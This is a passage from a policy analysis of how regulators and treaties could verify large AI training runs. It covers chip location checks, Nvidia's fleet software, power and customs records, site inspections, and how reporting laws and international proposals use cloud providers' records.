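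Other methods narrow the area by using past delays to estimate a chip's probable location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, but these estimates are easier to manipulate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an evader could shorten response times with private fibre lines, which avoid the congestion and detours of the ordinary internet. This can make a chip seem nearer than it is when its location is estimated from typical delays, but it can't get around the physical limit. An enforcement agency should therefore rely on the limit and put landmarks close to the sites it wants to check.

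Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, both tiny sums for this industry.

### Proving which chip replied

A quick reply proves only that some machine is near the landmark. To identify the chip, the verifier can use the secret key built into it for attestation. The landmark sends a random number, and the chip signs it with that key. A decoy machine near the landmark can't produce the signature, so it would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the answer, which would add to the measured delay. That delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the radius.

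Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, and could then put it in a decoy near the landmark and move the real chip anywhere. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and in small tests they recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key. It also describes a device that would measure its own location and reveal only that it was in a permitted area.

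Alpay and Alpay also use a fingerprint, based on the delays between a GPU's cores and its memory. They argue that it defeats decoys, but that seems too strong. Their location test timed replies from a network port on the server, not from the GPU, and one of their full scans of a GPU takes about 2.5 seconds. A decoy could therefore answer the timing messages while a GPU in another country produced the fingerprint.

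None of these methods works while a chip is in a box or on a ship, because the chip must be switched on and connected. A landmark also cannot locate a chip if the owner never lets it reply.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional software that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now offers fleet-monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers.

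On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one frontier cluster contains.

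The software checks a GPU's identity with a signature from the chip itself, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors older H100s and H200s without this check. Nvidia's introduction to the product explains the signatures but not how the software establishes location. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Someone with smuggled chips could choose not to install the software, and nobody would notice without a list of the chips that should be reporting.

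Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the companies it would be checking. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating one of its major customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, over suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the dealings with Megaspeed and said of the GPUs that Nvidia had "counted every one". The count may be right, but it comes from the company that sold the chips. A regulator would have better evidence if it ran the landmark servers itself and received the signed replies directly.

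### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the Act's supporters got the approval of the last senator they needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, so the Act was not yet law.

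The March version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic on-site audits would qualify, so the Act would not necessarily require tracking by signal delay. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

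Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by the companies as another option. If the department chose it, the check would again depend on the word of a company with something to lose.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some customers is better evidence that at least a basic system is feasible.

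The Act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not provide location data for a site in the United States, such as the one in Texas where OpenAI trained Astra.

### Power supply and satellite images

A large site is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of a B200 as 1,000 watts. Nvidia's complete eight-GPU servers draw up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and about 14.3 kilowatts with B200s. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 20 per cent.

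| Load of 100,000 chips | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 70 MW | 100 MW |
| Complete servers at maximum power | 128 MW | 179 MW |
| Whole site | 153 MW | 215 MW |

Actual loads are usually lower, because servers don't run at maximum power all the time. Colossus 1, the cluster that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, draws about 136 megawatts per 100,000 GPUs.

A load of 153 megawatts is about the average demand of 125,000 American homes. It requires rows of cooling equipment and either a large grid connection or a power station on site. Satellites can photograph most of this during construction. The electricity company will also have records of the load.

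However, neither satellite images nor the electricity bill shows who the tenants are. The meter at the grid connection measures the whole site, so the reading can be the same for one tenant with 100,000 chips as for ten tenants with 10,000 each. Epoch AI compiles its list of data centres largely from satellite images, permits and company statements, but it names no user for Oracle's site in Batam or CoreWeave's in Denton.

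Tom's Hardware calls it virtually impossible to work out the number of accelerators from power use alone. On the figures above, a site drawing 153 megawatts could hold 100,000 H100s or about 71,000 B200s, and the B200s together would have roughly 60 per cent more computing power.

Power use does limit how large a run could have been. Running at full speed for 90 days with 16-bit numbers, those H100s could complete 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the B200s 1.2 × 10^27. A site that drew only 5 megawatts could not have completed 10^26 FLOP in that time with either chip, even with 8-bit numbers.

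Fast power readings might also reveal the pulses of a training run, unless the operator smoothed them out as Meta does. This kind of evidence does little to help enforce the American export threshold, because 758 H100s draw only about a megawatt, which is hard to distinguish from the other loads in a data centre.

### Customs records and chip registries

Customs records can show how many chips entered a country and who declared them. American exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can read these filings. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre through invoices, transport documents and warehouse receipts. They rate its effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and the trail becomes hard to follow once chips reach the many small resellers. Export filings show how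 many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it still has.

A registry listing every chip's serial number, owner and location would help. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick chips from it at random and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time.

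A fairly small sample would be enough to detect large-scale diversion. If an owner had secretly moved 5 per cent of its chips abroad, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. If it had moved only 1 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent.

Malaysia, one of the main destinations for advanced chips, doesn't yet have such records. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of buyers.

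On 12 November Johari announced plans for a law that would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know the location of each data centre and the companies behind it. By then Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of which were operating. The requirement will cover only GPUs under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027.

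Officials could compare a data centre's chip imports with its power use to look for missing chips. Suppose a data centre had imported 20,000 B200s but drew only 10 megawatts. Running all of them near maximum power would take about 43 megawatts, so most were probably idle, still in their boxes or somewhere else. An operator could disguise the gap by running older chips or heaters. Officials would therefore need to visit the site, but Johari has not said whether they will, or whether operators must disclose serial numbers.

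When he announced the law, Johari said that some tenants had imported GPUs into Malaysia and then re-exported them. Later in November he told Malaysiakini, in *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, that he had not seen documents proving this and that investigators would check shipping manifests. A manifest would settle the matter only if the exporter had declared the goods honestly.

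The disclosures may not identify the final users either. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times points out that a company renting out only space and power may know little about who uses the computing capacity.

### Inspecting the site

An inspector can check serial numbers, count servers and compare both with the registry. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive and someone can still stage the evidence.

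In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved replacing servers that had gone to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Because counting servers would not expose such replicas, an inspector should switch on a random sample and have the chips sign a message with their keys.

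Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones, but a company could show the inspector footage from another building or AI-generated footage. The inspector can make this harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

An inspection also covers only sites the inspector knows about. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s partly because it relied on inspecting individual facilities. Satellite images and power records can help inspectors find large undeclared data centres.

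### Questions that still depend on the provider

The table shows how far each check can answer the four questions about a large job without the provider's records.

| Check | Who the customer is | Where the machines are | Whether it is training | How much compute it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay with a signed reply | No | Yes, for chips that reply | No | No |
| Power supply | No | Yes, for large sites | Sometimes, from pulses | An upper limit for the site |
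| Satellite images | No | Yes, for large sites | No | A rough upper limit |
| Customs records and registry | The importer or owner, not the tenant | The declared location | No | An upper limit from the number of chips |
| Site inspection | No, except from records kept there | Yes | Only with the inspector's own sensors | An upper limit from the number of chips |

Location is the part of a provider's account that outsiders can check best, but their checks locate hardware, not the jobs running on it. Even with proof of where every chip in a building is, a regulator needs the provider's placement records to learn which chips a particular run used.

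An inspector with a power-cable sensor like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used could recognise training, but would need the provider's permission or a legal right to enter.

The customer's identity is the hardest fact to establish independently. A regulator usually has to get the name from the provider, unless the developer announces where it trains, as OpenAI has done, or an employee reveals it. Once the regulator has a name, it can check for itself who owns the customer.

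Independent evidence can make a provider's records harder to falsify. Suppose a registry and an inspection establish that a provider has 50,000 working accelerators, which could supply 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the provider's bills and maintenance logs account for only 86.4 million, the missing 21.6 million equal 10,000 chips running around the clock for the whole period. The regulator wouldn't know who had used them or for what, but it could ask the provider to explain the missing hours and check the site's power use to see whether the chips had been idle.

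## How reporting laws and treaty proposals use provider records

A regulator can demand an explanation for missing chip-hours only if a law or agreement gives it that right. As of early December 2026, the main laws on large training runs require reports from developers and nothing from cloud providers. Treaty proposals mostly rely on evidence from chips and inspectors rather than provider records, because a government could order its own providers to lie.

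### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly required reports about both training runs and the clusters that could host them. Under Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

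Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster was large if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second.

A provider could write the cluster report from its hardware inventory, which lists every chip and the building it is in. Officials could have caught a company that left out a cluster only by comparing its report with chip sales, power use or satellite images. Developers reported their own training runs. A provider's bills could have shown the most computing a run could have used, but nobody had to send officials the bills for American customers.

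The cluster reports would also have missed some large runs, because a cluster too small to be reported could still finish a run large enough to be reported itself. It takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 50,500 with 8-bit ones, but 38,000 H100s can reach the run threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Providers would have had trouble spotting jobs that crossed the biological threshold. Just 38 H100s could reach 10^23 operations in 90 days, so such a job would not have stood out by size, and a provider normally can't see whether a customer is training on DNA or on text.

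The order also called for reports on foreign customers who train large models on American clouds, but the rule proposed in January 2024 never took effect, so providers never had to file them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order demonstrated that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, which goes too far for reports about customers. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

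### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. About 3,800 H100s could perform that many in 90 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

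The EU AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company behind a model. A cloud company that only rents out the chips is not a provider, and the Act does not require it to report its customers' training runs. The Commission can demand documents from the developer, including the number of operations, the training time and the energy used, and can fine it for false answers. Under a separate EU directive, operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts report their energy use each year, but not who their tenants are.

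In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues examined how officials could check developers' figures. They considered how developers could cheat by understating the compute of a declared run or by not declaring the run at all. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the main proposal for using cloud providers in oversight, so the study is not independent support for that proposal.

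### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check uses only the developer's own information to estimate the compute twice, once from its hardware and once from the size of the model and its training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach, so a false figure could differ from the other estimate by several times and still pass as a rough estimate.

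Energy use provides a third estimate. For example, a developer might declare 9 × 10^24 operations on H100s, just under the threshold, while its energy records show its servers used 40 gigawatt-hours. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.275 kilowatts, that is about 31 million chip-hours. At 34 per cent utilisation, the chips would have performed about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, roughly four times the declared figure.

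The developer would have to explain the difference, but it could hide the difference by falsifying the energy figure too. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's statements with one another cannot detect fraud. The Commission would need evidence from someone other than the developer to detect it.

A cloud provider could supply the information for EU reporting from its bills and measurements. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but legally difficult, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or work with other governments.

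They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance and the providers can refuse. This would help an honest developer whose figures look odd, but it would do much less to expose a dishonest one, which could choose what to show. If it had used 6 × 10^24 operations at each of two providers, it could submit an accurate statement from one and omit the other. The Commission would need to ask every large provider whether the developer had been a customer, and get answers from all of them, including those that had never hosted it.

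### Finding an undeclared run

If a developer never declares its model, the Commission has no figure to check. To find such developers, officials would first need a list of companies able to carry out a large run. They could then check whether any of these companies had released a model in the EU without notifying the Commission. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to build the list.

Cloud providers could use know-your-customer checks to identify every customer with more than a set amount of computing power. They always have billing records, but if their identity records name only a reseller or front company, the resulting list of customers would show that company instead of the customer behind it.

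The other way is to map the large clusters and their owners. Some companies publish this information, as Meta did when it announced it was buying 350,000 H100s. Governments could also require owners to register their clusters and require chip sellers to disclose large sales. Erben and colleagues would use satellite images and similar surveillance only as a last resort, for companies suspected of persistent fraud. A map would cover companies that own their servers and so have no cloud provider to report them. But it would not show who rents the clusters, so the two methods work better together.

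Officials could also estimate how much compute was used to train a finished model from its test scores, because performance improves fairly predictably with training compute. Such an estimate might expose a developer that declared a hundredth of the real figure. It would be a poor way to settle a case near the threshold, because better training methods can produce the same scores with much less compute.

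Employees are another source of information. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and Erben and colleagues want those protections to cover staff at cloud companies as well as at developers. An engineer who had helped set up a cluster might know of a run missing from the official reports.

The study also recommends that a developer notify the Commission when it commits its computing resources to the run, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. Developers typically plan their infrastructure three to twelve months ahead, so a provider may have a signed contract for the cluster long before then. Officials who saw the contract would have earlier warning, but they would learn only that the developer would soon have enough chips for a large run.

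### Duties in California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), the bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop and took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it would have applied to both developers and the companies that supplied their computing power.

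The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required the operator of a computing cluster to have written procedures for any customer renting enough capacity to train such a model. The operator could have identified these customers from its billing records, but would have had to ask them what they planned to do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* defines a cluster using the same speeds as Biden's order but does not require the machines to be in one data centre, so several linked buildings could have counted as one cluster.

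Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the four main duties the law places on developers. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents. The text of the law on Counsel Stack defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The law covers a cloud company that trains such models itself, as Google does, but not one that only hosts somebody else's training run.

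New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates large developers but not the cloud providers they rent from. If a developer in either state wrongly claimed to be below the threshold, the state would have no routine provider reports to check the claim against.

### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the leading federal safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists duties for developers and for the independent organisations that would assess them, but again none for cloud providers.

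The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make cloud providers' records useful for checking how much computation went into a model and how much its developer spent. The bill counts a model's original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Checking that total would require billing records for every stage, possibly from several providers over several years. The strictest rules would apply to companies with revenues above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. For a developer that rents its chips, much of that spending would be payments to cloud providers.

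Independent assessors would have access at any time to the largest developers' unredacted records, which could include cloud invoices. An assessor who suspected that an invoice was missing or altered could ask the cloud provider directly to confirm the amounts, as financial auditors do with a company's bank. The summary gives the assessor no power to make the provider answer.

Congress has not passed the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might proceed without her fellow sponsor, Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, safety incidents and AI systems that help build their successors, not cloud providers.

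Other proposals also focus on developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A provider's invoices would be excellent evidence of that amount. But Erben and colleagues estimate that computing prices fall by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after five years $100 million would buy about 4.5 times as many operations. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and the framework behind it applies only to the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

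A ban would depend on providers more than a reporting law does, because a developer has no reason to report an illegal training run. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Officials enforcing such a pause would need someone other than the developer to report suspicious jobs.

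Congress is more willing to regulate data centres for other reasons. A pending bill would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 50-megawatt site could run about 33,000 H100s. The reports could help officials check a developer's energy figures, but only if the developer was the site's sole tenant.

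Export control is the main exception to the focus on developers. The November 2026 rule already makes foreign data centres account for their customers. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers also want to use the annual defence bill to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to the most advanced chips. American law therefore requires more information about a Chinese tenant in Malaysia than about an American tenant training a frontier model in Texas.

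| Scheme | Who reports | Provider record that would help | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, runs (revoked) | Developer | Bills; measured chip activity | Officials have only the developer's total |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Cluster's owner | Hardware inventory | The cluster may stay unknown |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Bills and power readings | Officials can compare only the developer's own estimates |
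| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer | Bills, to test whether a model is covered | A covered developer may escape the rules |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer and its assessor | Bills for all stages of training | The total may omit a stage |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | AI company | Invoices | The cost may appear to be under $100 million |
| Environmental reporting (bill) | Data centre operator | Site energy records | The regulator seeks a correction and may later impose a penalty |

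All these records exist in some form, except for measurements of chip activity on many clusters that tenants run themselves. But nobody has to send the records to the regulator, which is a problem for the safety laws.

### Why treaties need different evidence

A domestic regulator can punish a provider that falsifies its records. But under a treaty between the United States and China, each country's providers would answer to the government that the other country wanted to check. If China's government were secretly backing a forbidden training run, it could tell a Chinese provider to report the run as a chatbot service, and American inspectors would have no authority over the company.

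Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes getting evidence from the chips themselves:

1. While a chip is training a model, it occasionally calculates a fingerprint of the weights in its memory and stores it in a log.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including its data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors collect logs from a random sample of chips and match the fingerprints with the checkpoints of declared runs.
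4. They repeat parts of the training to confirm that the declared data and settings really produce those checkpoints.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of a violation. The developer would not have to give its model to a foreign inspector, because both sides could do the checking on a neutral cluster they trust.

The sample can be small because a large run uses so many chips. If 38,000 of a country's million registered chips had taken part in a secret run, a random sample of 78 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need a complete list of chips, which Shavit would get by monitoring the supply chain, but they would not need the provider to tell them where the run took place. A provider's inventory could help check that list, but if both omitted a building full of smuggled chips, the sample would miss it.

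Erben and colleagues describe the hardware as not yet available, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that current methods of proving how a model was trained are not provably secure.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat several to cheat. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

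The six do not include the provider's own records. A monitoring device on the network could collect much the same traffic data as the provider's switches, but both governments could examine the device before installing it. Provider records would be a useful supplement, because inspectors could check them for jobs that the devices had detected but the provider had left out. Many of these devices have also yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

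Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take almost six years to perform 10^24 operations at 34 per cent utilisation, so the cluster limit leaves a wide margin for better methods and hidden chips.

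The usual argument for relying on cloud providers, that only a few can host a frontier run, is weaker at a threshold of 10^24 operations. About 380 H100s could complete that many in 90 days, and many companies and universities have that much hardware. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them. Provider inventories could help with the first count of chips, but a false inventory could hide a cluster, so inspectors would have to compare inventories with sales records and visit the sites.

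### Where provider records fit best

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (the April 2026 taxonomy) compares 20 mechanisms across four settings: domestic law, agreements between two states, treaties among many states, and voluntary industry action. It rates cloud billing and usage records as deployable now and well suited to domestic law. Its core tools for a treaty include physical inspections, on-chip counters and proof of how a developer trained its model, but not these records. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, not a survey of engineers, but the reasoning about who controls the evidence is sound.

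Most of the tools that treaties need are not ready yet. The taxonomy cites an estimate that chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then need another four years to become widespread. If work started now, the mechanisms would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. States that signed a treaty in 2027 would at first have to rely on inspections, power readings and whatever the providers disclosed, even if they didn't fully trust the disclosures.

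A looser agreement would use provider records as its main source. The taxonomy's example is the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's enforcement. In a similar scheme for computing, each country would require its own cloud providers to identify large customers and keep records of their usage. Other members would review the work of that country's regulator without reading every customer's bill.

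Reviews of regulators could work among allies, who mostly want to stop companies from exploiting differences between their laws. They would be a weak check on a rival government. A review can find that a regulator has too few staff or never inspects anyone, but a government could protect one secret run while enforcing the rules properly in every other case.

### When thresholds lose their meaning

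The compute researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Developers can also let a model do more computing when it answers a question, or fine-tune an existing model using less than 1 per cent of its original training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its outputs to train a smaller one below the threshold.

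Erben and colleagues accept much of this but would use the threshold differently. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of marking a permanent level of danger. Regulators would review it continually and raise it as the largest runs grew, by their estimate four- to fivefold a year. The EU can also designate a smaller model as risky because of its capabilities, regardless of how much compute it used.

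That is a good reply if the aim is to supervise the leading developers, but it doesn't help with a dangerous capability that takes much less compute than it once did. If the compute needed for that capability halved every year, a run that takes 38,000 H100s for 90 days today would need about 4,800 in three years. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold, but lowering it to keep covering such runs would take a new law.

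If training became more efficient, a bill for 4,800 chips would still be accurate, but it would no longer narrow the search to a handful of customers, and the provider would have many more innocent jobs to examine. Distillation is easier to deal with, at least at first, because the teacher model's training run would still appear in the records. Under California's definition, training the teacher model would make the company a frontier developer even if it never released that model.

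### Trade secrets and privacy

Customers would want to keep records of their computing from some governments as well as from rivals, because a repressive government could use the records to find researchers it disliked. According to the taxonomy, perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, and even technical methods for protecting secrets weaken verification in some way.

Provider records may still be the less intrusive option. Erben and colleagues want developers to support their compute estimates with details of the cluster, the model's design, the training method and the size of the dataset. A regulator that could confirm the compute total with a cloud provider would have less need for these details. In most cases, it would need only the account name, the number and type of chips, and the dates, all of which the provider already has.

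However, the regulator would be creating a central list of the world's largest training runs, which spies and competitors would want to steal. It could limit the damage from a theft by collecting records only for runs above the threshold and deleting those it no longer needed. These steps would not stop officials from misusing the records for another purpose. Preventing that would require legal limits and a court willing to enforce them.

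### Moving to another country

Customers might avoid a reporting law by renting chips somewhere with weaker rules. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in South-East Asia, which is strong evidence that demand can cross borders. But those companies could not buy the chips at home at all, so generalizing from them would overestimate how many developers would move to avoid a report. An American developer would have to find tens of thousands of spare accelerators abroad and set up its software on them, just to avoid some paperwork. A ban or a long licensing delay would give it a much stronger reason to leave.

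Moving a training run abroad doesn't always remove the duty to report. The EU's rules apply to models that developers place on the European market, wherever they trained them. A developer that moved its run from Sweden to Malaysia would still have to notify the Commission before selling the model in Europe, though the Commission might find it harder to get the provider's records. Common rules among the countries with the most chips would reduce that problem, but they wouldn't cover a developer that left the cloud and bought its own servers.

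### Working for one government

Cloud providers that report on foreign customers may be seen as agents of their home state. The American rule of November 2026 strengthens this objection, because a Malaysian company may now have to question its customers on behalf of the US government.

Countries that import their chips have further reasons to object. The taxonomy cites fears of "AI protectionism" and American dominance, and warns that many states would reject any system that let one country switch off their hardware. Reporting is milder than a remote off-switch, but an Indian developer might still choose a non-American cloud if American providers had to report every large job to the US government. Those providers would then lose business, and the government would no longer receive records of the developer's jobs.

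Providers could instead report to a regulator in the country where the data centre is, and the regulator would share information with other governments under an agreed procedure. This would give the host country some control and make the provider's legal position clearer, but it would also let that country delay or withhold a report. Allies might accept that risk, but the United States and China probably would not accept it from each other, so a treaty between them would still need inspectors or devices that both sides could trust.
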